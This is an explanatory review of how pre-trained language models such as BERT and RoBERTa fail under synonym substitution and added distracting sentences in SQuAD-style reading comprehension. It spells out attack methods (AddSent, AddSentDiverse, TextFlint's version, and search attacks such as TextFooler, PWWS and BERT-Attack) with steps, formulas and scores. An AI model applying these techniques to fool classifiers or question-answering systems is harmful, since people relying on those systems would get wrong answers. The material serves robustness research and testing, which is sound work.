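# Robustness of pre-trained language models to synonym substitution and distracting sentences, and how TextFlint tests it

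## Pre-trained language models and the two ways of testing them

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that developers first train on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapt to a task, such as answering questions about a passage. These models do well on standard reading tests, but many make mistakes when a tester replaces a few words of the passage with synonyms, or adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Neither change should affect the right answer. *TextFlint* (2021) describes a toolkit, built by researchers at Fudan University, that makes both changes so that anyone can run the same tests. It is less clear what causes the weakness, and in particular whether it depends on the pre-training objective, the prediction task developers train a model on before they use any labelled data.

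### Pre-training and fine-tuning

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI trained its first GPT model in two stages. The model first learned to predict text from more than 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on labelled examples of one task at a time, adding little more than an output layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the same two stages at Google, starting with 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia.

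Pre-training takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Each pre-training run of BERT took four days on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, while fine-tuning it to answer questions took about half an hour on a single Cloud TPU. Most users therefore download a pre-trained model and do only the fine-tuning, so they start with any weakness that came from pre-training. They still do this with old models. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, counted 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025.

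Three pre-training objectives matter here. All of them work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

**Masked language modelling** is BERT's main objective. The training program hides some tokens, and the model must predict them from the words on both sides. Given "my dog is ___", it should fill in "hairy". Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens for prediction. They put a blank marker in place of a picked token 80% of the time, put in a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple") and left the word alone in the remaining 10%, because the marker never turns up in fine-tuning and they did not want the model to rely on it. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

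$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $M$ is the set of picked positions, $\tilde{x}$ is the text after the program has altered it, and $p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability the model gives to the original token $x_i$. If the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Only the original word earns credit. A model that bets everything on "furry" pays as much as one that bets everything on "apple", and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives*, call the sensible guess a false negative.

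**Replaced-token detection** gives the model a different job, which is to point out the words that do not belong to the original text. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, proposed it because a masked model learns from only 15% of the tokens it reads. They trained two networks together. A small one, the generator, is itself a masked language model, and it fills the blanks with words sampled from its own predictions. The other, the discriminator, then judges every token in the result. If the generator produces "my dog is angry", the discriminator should mark "angry" as replaced and the other three words as original. If the generator happens to guess "hairy", the right label is "original". Write $D_t$ for the probability the discriminator gives to token $t$ being original, and let $r_t$ be 1 if the token differs from the original and 0 if it does not. The loss is then

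$$L_{\text{replaced}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[(1-r_t)\log D_t + r_t \log(1-D_t)\big].$$

The sum runs over all $n$ tokens, not just the few that were picked. Training minimises the generator's masked loss plus this loss multiplied by a fixed weight. Clark and colleagues then discarded the generator and fine-tuned the discriminator, which is the model called ELECTRA. At the same size and with the same computing budget as the smaller BERT, ELECTRA averaged 85.1 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with BERT's 82.2.

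**Next-word prediction** is the objective of the GPT models. The model reads "my dog is" and must predict "hairy". Its loss is

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right of the current position is hidden. The model learns from every token, as ELECTRA does, but it cannot use later words to interpret earlier ones.

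### SQuAD and its two scores

Most of the experiments on distracting sentences use one dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write questions about them, 107,785 in all. The answer to each question is a span of the passage, that is, an unbroken run of its words. An invented example in the same form will serve for all the tests that follow:

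> Arle lies on a wide river. Maria Voss designed the bridge at Arle, which opened in 1931. Before that, people crossed by ferry.
>
> Question: Who designed the bridge at Arle?
>
> Answer: Maria Voss

To answer a question, a fine-tuned BERT gives each word of the passage one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. For each candidate span, it adds the first word's start score to the last word's end score, then returns the span with the highest total. Here "Maria" should get the highest start score and "Voss" the highest end score.

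Rajpurkar and colleagues defined two measures for marking the answers, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions on which the model returns exactly one of the reference answers. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered collections of words and combines precision (the share of predicted words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of reference words that are in the prediction):

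$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a model that writes its answers freely, instead of marking a span, returns "designer Maria Voss". EM is 0 because the strings differ. Two of the three predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. If a question has several reference answers, the one that gives the highest F1 counts, and the score for a test set is the average over its questions. In the original paper, human answers scored 77.0 on EM and 86.8 on F1. They lost marks mostly because two people marked slightly different spans, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

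The training objective clearly affects these measures. Devlin and colleagues trained two versions of BERT on the same data, both without the full model's extra sentence-pairing task. The masked version reached an F1 of 87.9 on SQuAD and the left-to-right version 77.8. Part of that gap arises because a left-to-right model has to score a word as the start of an answer before it has read the rest of the sentence. Adding a layer that reads in both directions raised its score to 84.9. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 models of up to a billion parameters, all of which could read in both directions during fine-tuning. Masked pre-training still gave better results on question answering, where the gap was wider than on any other type of task tested. However, next-word models matched or beat masked ones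 at labelling individual words, and next-word training followed by masked training beat masked training alone for the same amount of computing.

The paired models of Weller and colleagues share their data, architecture and training recipe, but they differ both in objective and in whether the network can use words to the right during pre-training. Comparing BERT with ELECTRA comes closer to isolating the objective, because both use context from both directions. All the scores compared here come from unaltered text, so we cannot tell from a ten-point gain on SQuAD whether a model has also become harder to fool.

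### Two alterations and two opposite failures

Synonym substitution replaces words with others of similar meaning. In the running example, a tester might change "designed" to "planned", making the passage read "Maria Voss planned the bridge at Arle". The answer is still Maria Voss. "Built" would be a worse choice, because the person who builds a bridge is often not its designer, and the altered passage might no longer answer the question. The ordinary test already includes some of this variation. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that a third of them used a synonym of the wording in the passage.

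A distraction attack leaves the original sentences alone and adds a new one:

> The tunnel at Brenk was designed by Paul Lindt.

The added sentence shares the word "designed" with the question and contains a person's name, but it is about a different structure in a different town. A model that scores spans now has "Paul Lindt" as one more candidate. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) introduced AddSentDiverse, a distraction attack that also varies where the sentence is added and what fake answer it contains.

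In both failures, the right answer stays the same but the model gives a different one. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) explained why the two are opposites. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning has not changed, as when an image classifier mislabels a picture after someone adds noise too faint to see. A model that stops answering "Maria Voss" when "designed" becomes "planned" is oversensitive. An overstable model fails to notice that a sentence says something different. In Jia and Liang's example, a model treats a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. A model that answers "Paul Lindt" has confused the tunnel with the bridge in the same way. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) applied the same terms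 to dialogue systems.

A good score on synonyms is therefore weak evidence about distractors, because a model can pass the synonym test for the same reason it fails the distractor test. A model that matched question to passage by loose resemblance would hardly be affected by "planned", and it would accept the tunnel at Brenk just as easily.

The two failures may also have different causes. Oversensitivity to synonyms plausibly comes from the pre-training objective. Masked language modelling penalises "furry" where the text had "hairy", and replaced-token detection goes further by training the model to flag "furry" as a replacement. For overstability, the fine-tuning data is a strong alternative explanation. Wang and Bansal point out that most SQuAD answers are in sentences built much like the question, so a model that picks the most similar sentence is rarely wrong during training and gets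 little training signal to learn a better method. Both explanations remain hypotheses until someone changes the objective, holds everything else fixed and runs both tests.

### Fixed rules or a search

Either alteration can be made in two ways. A transformation alters test data by fixed rules, without querying the model under test. A search-based attack queries the model, trying one change after another until the model makes a mistake. In the running example, a transformation might replace "designed" with the first suitable entry in a thesaurus. A search would try "planned", "drafted" and "devised" in turn, then synonyms for "bridge" and "opened", and keep the first version that produced a wrong answer. *TextFlint* offers the two separately, and only its attack recipes need the model's prediction scores.

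Jia and Liang's experiments show how much further a model's score falls when the test searches for the most damaging distractor. For each question, they prepared up to five distracting sentences, all checked by people. Their AddOneSent test inserts one of these at random, while AddSent tries each on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. BiDAF, a question-answering network from 2016, scored an F1 of 75.5 on the original passages, 45.7 with a random distractor and 34.3 with the worst one. Both tests use the same pool of sentences, so the 11.4-point difference between them is due only to how the distractor is chosen. Their most aggressive method, AddAny, assembles strings of unrelated words and can need thousands of model queries for a single question.

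The two methods therefore measure different things. A transformation gives every model the same altered test, so it is well suited to comparing pre-training objectives, though it will miss weaknesses that its rules do not cover. A search builds a separate test for each model and comes closer to the worst case. Its result depends on how long it ran and what information about the model it could use, so researchers who use search-based attacks report additional figures. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for instance, reports the accuracy under attack, the percentage of attacks that succeed and the average number of queries a successful attack needs.

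### Measuring the damage

The absolute drop is a model's score on the original data minus its score on the altered data. The retained share is the score on the altered data divided by the score on the original data. These two measures can rank two models in opposite orders, as they do for two of the systems that Jia and Liang tested with AddSent.

| Model | Original F1 | F1 with distractor | Absolute drop | Retained share |
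|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 46% |
| Mnemonic Reader (single model) | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 59% |

The logistic regression, a simple statistical baseline, lost fewer points than the other model, largely because it had fewer to lose, but it kept a much smaller share of its original score. The retained share is the fairer comparison for models that start from different scores, as models with different objectives usually do. It needs to be read alongside the original score, because a model that starts with a very low score can keep 90% of it and still perform poorly.

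Many papers report the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the retained share (the altered score divided by the original score). *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced it to compare attacks across datasets, and *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses it for generated text. Readers have to check which kind of drop a paper means, since the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) allows the difference to be either absolute or a percentage. A "20% drop" from a score of 80 could leave 60 if the drop is absolute, or 64 if it is a percentage of the original score.

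Ratios can also be misleading when the original score is near zero. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 produces a drop rate of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 produces a drop rate of −7. If the original score is 0 and the altered score is not, the rate is undefined. This is a serious problem when averaging the rates of individual questions, because a single lucky improvement can outweigh several failures. It matters much less when the ratio compares two scores for a whole test set, as in the table.

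## Experiments with distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang produced the distracting sentences for their AddSent test in four steps:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It swaps names and numbers for the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors that puts words with similar uses close together. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, the program gives up and leaves the passage as it was.
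2. The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and looks up the single fake answer that Jia and Liang chose for that type. For a person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, here "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

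The distracting sentence then goes at the end of the passage, because at the beginning it would displace the topic sentence, and in the middle it might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

In the running example, the question is "Who designed the bridge at Arle?" The rules leave "designed" alone because it is a verb, and "bridge" has no antonym, so only the town changes. Suppose the nearest place name is Brenk. Since Maria Voss is a person, the passage becomes:

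> Arle lies on a wide river. Maria Voss designed the bridge at Arle, which opened in 1931. Before that, people crossed by ferry. Jeff Dean designed the bridge at Brenk.

Only the name of the town now separates the right sentence from the wrong one.

### The fall in scores

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on 1,000 SQuAD questions and sixteen published systems. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every system lost at least 27 points. They had developed the attack on only four of the systems, so its effect on the other twelve shows that it was not tuned to a particular model. Human F1 fell by 13 points, which Jia and Liang attributed mostly to ordinary mistakes. When a random distractor replaced the most damaging one, the average F1 over the sixteen systems came to 46.6.

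Jia and Liang's AddAny attack builds a distractor without regard to grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most reduces the model's expected F1, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. AddAny reduced average F1 on the four development systems from 75.7 to 6.7. A variant called AddCommon, which uses only common words, reduced it to 46.1, so much of AddAny's effect comes from using the question's words.

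AddSent's sentences also transfer between models better than AddAny's. AddSent sentences chosen to fool Match-LSTM, another of the four systems, cut BiDAF's F1 to 40.3, compared with 34.3 for sentences chosen to fool BiDAF itself. With AddAny, the corresponding scores were 57.1 and 4.8. AddSent's grammatical sentences seem to exploit a weakness the models share, while much of the effect of AddAny's word strings is specific to one model. This makes AddSent more useful for comparing models.

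### Shortcuts in the training data

When AddSent turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly after the attack, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions, possibly because AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which can leave the added sentence less similar to a short question than to a long one.

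In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) measured how much each word in a question affected the model's answer. They moved gradually from an empty question to the real one and credited each word with its share of the change in the answer's probability. AddSent attacks were 50% more likely to succeed when the added sentence contained the nouns with the most credit. This correlation is consistent with the model's answers depending mostly on a few question words.

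Researchers call this kind of method a shortcut. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, trace shortcuts to unintended correlations in the data, which let a model solve a task easily without the skill the task was meant to test. The original passage about Arle allows two shortcuts. It names only one person, so a model can answer any "who" question with "Maria Voss". Only one sentence contains both "designed" and "bridge", so a model can also find the answer by matching words. Adding a sentence about Jeff Dean and his bridge makes both shortcuts unreliable.

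Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested whether the training data causes models to learn shortcuts. They made two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD items. In one of their two datasets, both versions have a question reworded by machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The hard version keeps the full passage, including other names or dates of the right type. The easy version leaves out the sentences that contain those other names or dates, so the model can pick the only person or date left. Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures containing 0% to 90% easy questions.

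BiDAF's F1 on hard questions fell from 69 when all its training questions were hard to 55 when 90% were easy, while its score on easy questions hardly changed. BERT did better overall but declined in the same way. Both models showed the same pattern on the second dataset, where the shortcut was to match words between the question and the passage. The easy questions were also quicker to learn. BERT reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy version and 350 with the hard one. Lai and colleagues conclude that a model learns the shortcut first and that, when the shortcut works on most of the training set, further training does little to teach the model anything harder.

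In a sample checked by hand, 6 of 36 answerable questions labeled "hard" did not need the skill they were meant to test. Such labeling errors probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one. BERT's pre-training was the same in every run, so its decline must have come from the fine-tuning data. A different pre-training objective might still have slowed that decline, but BERT was the only pre-trained model in the experiment.

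### Why retraining on AddSent failed

If a model learns the shortcut from its training data, adding counterexamples to that data should make the model rely on it less. Jia and Liang tested this by running AddSent on the training questions, without the costly correction by crowdworkers, and training BiDAF on the original and altered examples together. Its F1 on AddSent was 70.4, compared with 34.8 when trained on the original data alone, and it lost less than a point on ordinary questions.

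AddSentMod, a modified version of the test, puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses a different list of fake answers, so that "Jeff Dean" becomes "Charles Babbage". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, less than five points above the 34.3 scored by the model trained without distractors.

The retrained model had apparently learned new shortcuts. In every altered training example, the distractor was the last sentence and its fake answer came from a short list. A model could do well by ignoring the last sentence and never answering "Jeff Dean", without distinguishing the town of Brenk from the town of Arle. Neither rule excludes a distractor such as "Charles Babbage designed the bridge at Brenk" at the start of the passage.

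### AddSentDiverse and what it changed

Wang and Bansal designed AddSentDiverse to remove those two cues from the training data. It inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage. The sentence with the true answer then appears at the beginning, middle and end about as often as it does in ordinary SQuAD passages, so its position is almost no help in identifying the fake sentence. AddSentDiverse also draws each fake answer at random from the real SQuAD training answers of the same type. The fake answer to one question is the right answer to another, so a model that learned to reject particular names would get some questions wrong.

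Wang and Bansal tested the method on a model they call BSAE, which is stronger than BiDAF. It extends BiDAF with self-attention (a layer that compares each word of the passage with the others) and ELMo (word representations from a pre-trained language model). In January 2018 it was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. They trained it on ordinary SQuAD, on SQuAD with AddSent examples and on SQuAD with AddSentDiverse examples. Altered examples made up 20% of each mixed set.

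There were four tests with distractors. AddSent and AddSentMod were the same as before. AddSentPrepend moves AddSent's distractor to the start of the passage, and AddSentRandom puts it at a random point. All four count the model's worst answer, as AddSent does. The scores are F1:

| Training data | Original | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
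| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained on ordinary SQuAD kept about half its score wherever the distractor was placed. Training on AddSent raised the score on AddSent to 79.55, but the same model scored only 46.85 on AddSentMod. Most of that difference came from moving the distractor to the front, which lowered the score by 27.6 points. Changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. The model trained on AddSentDiverse did slightly worse on AddSent, at 76.95, but it scored about the same on all four tests and kept 92% of its original score on AddSentMod.

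The models differ only in their fine-tuning data, with the same architecture, ELMo representations and tests, so the table is good evidence that the AddSent-trained model relied on surface cues. It is weaker evidence that the AddSentDiverse-trained model compares meanings, because all four tests build their distractors with AddSent's rules for altering a question, and a model could in principle learn to recognise the kind of sentence those rules produce. The table also does not show how the pre-training objective affects robustness, because every row uses the same pre-trained component.

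### Position, fake answers and word relations

Wang and Bansal also changed one ingredient at a time. With everything else in AddSentDiverse fixed, they put the training distractors first, last, in the middle or at random:

| Place of distractor in training | F1, distractor last (AddSent) | F1, distractor first (AddSentPrepend) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
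| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

A model does best when the distractor is in the same position as in training. The last row appears to use the same recipe as AddSentDiverse in the main table, yet its AddSent score is 0.6 points lower. This shows roughly how much two runs can differ, so gaps of a point or less are weak evidence of a real difference.

An appendix to the paper offers a way to predict these results. Let $X$ be the position of the distractor in a training passage, counting from the front, and let $Y$ be the number of sentences after it. For a test passage of $n$ sentences, a model that has learned both patterns would suspect sentence $a$ in proportion to

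$$P(X = a) + P(Y = n - a).$$

If training always puts the distractor last, $Y$ is always 0. The second term is then 1 for the last sentence and 0 for the rest, so the model is most likely to treat the last sentence as the distractor. Wang and Bansal call the sum a probability, but it can exceed 1 here, so it is better read as a relative score. With random placement, the scores are nearly equal for all sentences.

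They used the formula to predict the outcome of two more placements. Always inserting the distractor as the third sentence should produce a model that handles distractors slightly better at the end of a passage than at the start. Always inserting it as the sixth should produce a much larger difference, because many SQuAD passages are short enough that the sixth sentence is at or near the end. Both predictions held. The model trained with the distractor third scored 75.47 on AddSent and 72.79 on AddSentPrepend, while the one trained with it sixth scored 77.73 and 64.42.

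The choice of fake answers mattered much less. When training placed the distracting sentences randomly but took the fake answers from a fixed list, the model scored 77.37 on AddSentPrepend and 73.65 on AddSentMod, which uses other names. When the fake answers came from the training set instead, it scored 77.45 and 77.06. Learning the list therefore accounted for three or four points, compared with more than 25 for learning the position.

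Wang and Bansal suspected that a third problem lay in the model's input. Word vectors come from the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two extra signals for each word in the question and the passage. One indicates whether the other text contains a WordNet synonym of the word, and the other whether it contains an antonym.

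| Model and training | Original F1 | AddSent F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BSAE, SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| BSAE with word relations, SQuAD only | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| BSAE, with AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| BSAE with word relations and AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

They report that the signals improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training. The table does not fully support this, since the signals add about two points on AddSent with or without adversarial training. The combination helps more clearly on ordinary questions, where the signals recover most of the one point lost through adversarial training. Both effects are small compared with the 34.5 points gained by changing the training data.

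Wang and Bansal sorted the best model's errors on AddSent by hand. In 88 cases (63.7%), the model was also wrong without a distractor. In another 46 (33.3%), it gave an answer from the distractor. Most of those distractors had a swapped name or were malformed sentences that did answer the question. The synonym and antonym signals offer little help with swapped names, because WordNet does not list names such as Arle and Brenk as antonyms.

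### From training data to test

AddSentDiverse was first used to make training data, but other researchers soon used it as a test. In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, Maharana and Bansal (2020) applied it to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that also uses masked language modelling. They used SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD extended with more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer. One distracting sentence reduced RoBERTa's F1 from 81.17 to 65.50, and two reduced it to 45.31.

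They also combined the distractor with synonym substitution in the sentence that holds the answer. The synonyms alone lowered the score by 9.2 points and the distractor alone by 15.7, but together they lowered it by 30.5, more than the sum of the two. One would expect this from a model that matches words, because the synonyms make the true sentence look less like the question while the distractor adds a sentence that looks more like it.

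Maharana and Bansal then trained RoBERTa on AddSentDiverse examples and tried it on alterations it had not seen:

| Test | F1, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | F1, trained with AddSentDiverse added |
|---|---|---|
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 76.52 |
| Synonyms in the answer sentence | 71.97 | 77.28 |
| Reworded question | 43.67 | 45.23 |
| Distractor present, true answer removed | 77.75 | 70.91 |

The training carried over well to two distractors and, to a lesser extent, to synonyms. In the last row, the true answer has been removed, so the model should decline to answer, but it declined less often after the extra training. It may have learned to choose the better of two candidates without learning to check whether either answers the question.

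In the paper, RoBERTa trained on a mixture of six alterations scored 68.00 with one distractor and 79.44 with two, and it is hard to see why a second misleading sentence should help. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), which also used RoBERTa, supports the general finding that such training has a narrow effect. Training on one kind of attack mostly helped against that attack and generally lowered scores on the other tests, with a few exceptions between similar attacks. Training on a mixture of four attacks improved the results on all of them but slightly lowered the score on the original test.

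*TextFlint*'s version of AddSentDiverse differs from the original algorithm. It always inserts the distractor just before the sentence that contains the answer, and it takes the fake answers from a fixed list in TextFlint's *MRC Sample Class*. The list again uses "Jeff Dean" for a person and "Chicago" for a place. TextFlint's programmers borrowed most of that file from Jia and Liang's code. No crowdworkers correct the distractors, and the example given in the code is "The UNICEF team of Kew Gardens represented the UNICEF at Champ Bowl 40." In the running example, the sentence about Jeff Dean's bridge at Brenk would come directly before the one about Maria Voss's bridge at Arle.

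Scores under the shared name are not comparable, because the models, the datasets and the placement of the distractor all differ. BERT's F1 falls from 87.1 to 32.5 on TextFlint's version, compared with a loss of 15.7 points for RoBERTa. Training on SQuAD 2.0 may also give some protection, because crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones, and a model that relies on matching words gets those wrong during training. TextFlint's fixed placement and fixed names are not an obvious flaw when testing a model that has never trained on distractors. They would matter if someone used TextFlint's output as training data, since a model could learn that the answer always comes in the sentence after the one that mentions Jeff Dean.

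## Synonym attacks that search for a model's mistakes

Most published synonym attacks target classifiers, which give a whole text one label, so the examples are mostly reviews and news items rather than questions about a passage.

### The search problem

Let $x = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ be a text, $y$ its correct label and $F(x)$ the label the model gives, which is also $y$ before the attack. Each position $i$ has a set $S_i$ that contains the original word and its permitted replacements. The allowed set consists of every text that takes one word from each $S_i$:

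$$B(x) = \{(w'_1, \dots, w'_n) : w'_i \in S_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The attacker wants a text $x'$ in $B(x)$ for which $F(x') \neq y$. Most attacks add limits, such as a minimum similarity between $x$ and $x'$, a matching part of speech or a maximum number of changed words.

The number of allowed texts is the product of the sizes of the sets. A review with ten replaceable words and four synonyms for each has $5^{10}$ versions, nearly ten million. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of $10^{31}$ versions per film review in IMDB, a standard dataset for sentiment classification. Nobody can try them all, so an attack needs a way to choose among them.

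### Four attacks, 2018 to 2020

The four best-known attacks all use the probabilities that the model gives to each label, but none needs access to its weights.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered copies of a text and combines the better ones. To make each copy, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It finds up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance in a version of the GloVe word vectors that keeps synonyms close and antonyms far apart. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the context, then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The first generation has 60 copies. In each later generation, the algorithm draws pairs of copies, mixes their words at random and alters each result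 once more. The search succeeds when a copy receives the wrong label. It fails after 20 generations, or if it has changed more than 20% of a review.

The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews against an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads word by word. A version that made the same alterations one after another, without a population, succeeded on 52%. Jia and colleagues pointed out that the program can replace a replacement, so a word may drift from its original meaning. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a toolkit of published attacks, lists a version that doesn't replace replacements.

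Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took their candidates from WordNet instead. Their method, PWWS, also swaps names, using the most frequent name of the same type from texts with other labels. For each word, the program finds the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label and records the reduction, $\Delta P_i$. It also measures the word's saliency $s_i$, the reduction when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The two numbers together set the order of replacement:

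$$H_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} \, \Delta P_i.$$

Because of the exponential, a word with a saliency of 0.3 gets only 1.35 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0, so the order depends mostly on $\Delta P_i$. The program replaces words from the highest score down until the label changes. It does not limit the number of changes or compare the meaning of the changed text with the original. The TextAttack version differs only in that it cannot change the same word twice or change stop words (common words such as "the"). PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 5.5% by changing 3.8% of the words. Ren and colleagues did not test BERT.

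PWWS tries every synonym of every word before it changes anything. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, saves queries by ranking the words first and then trying replacements only for as many as it needs. It ranks them by deleting each word in turn. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of the word is

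$$I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

as long as the label stays the same. If the deletion changes the label to $\bar{y}$, the program adds the gain in the new label's probability, $p_{\bar{y}}(x_{\setminus i}) - p_{\bar{y}}(x)$.

Take the invented review "A warm, funny film with a slow start", and suppose a model gives it a probability of 0.90 of being positive:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
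|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.45 | (0.90 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.10) = 0.90 |
| funny | 0.62 | 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01 |
| start | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |
| slow | 0.96 | 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06 |

Deleting "warm" changes the label to negative. With only two labels, the second term always equals the first, so the score doubles for any word whose deletion flips the label.

TextFooler skips stop words and starts with "warm". It collects up to 50 neighbours from word vectors adjusted in the same way as Alzantot's, then removes those with a different part of speech and those that would change the text too much, as measured by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. Suppose "cordial" and "hot" remain and reduce the probability to 0.58 and 0.71. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "cordial" and moves on to "funny". Replacing it with "amusing"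 gives 0.47, and "comical" gives 0.41. Both change the label, so TextFooler chooses the one that leaves the text closer to the original, say "amusing", even though "comical" lowers the probability further. The result is "A cordial, amusing film with a slow start."

This took 13 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions (the program tests the stop words too) and four for the replacements. TextFooler doesn't limit how many words it changes. It stops when the label changes or it has no words left to try.

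*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose replacements. Pre-training counts "furry" as wrong where the original word was "hairy", but an attacker can use such words as substitutes. The program gives the whole text to BERT without fine-tuning and takes the most probable words at each position. It leaves the original word visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would find "dog" just as likely. A single run supplies candidates for every position, and they fit the context, which thesaurus entries may not.

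BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it masks each word instead of deleting it. It works through only a fixed share of the words, those ranked highest, and stops as soon as the label changes. It does not check parts of speech, but it removes stop words from the candidates and applies a similarity threshold. In sentiment tasks it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT predicts both "good" and "bad" for the same position.

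### Results on BERT

Li and colleagues ran three of these attacks on BERT models they had fine-tuned for IMDB and for AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories. The TextFooler rows match the figures in Jin and colleagues' own paper.

| Dataset | Attack | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | not given | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
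| IMDB | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG News | Genetic | not given | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

BERT retains between 11% and 15% of its original accuracy under TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The attacks change a much larger share of the words on AG News than on IMDB, mainly because AG News texts are shorter. BERT-Attack changes 4.4% of the words in an average IMDB review, or about nine words, and 15.4% in an average AG News item, or about seven.

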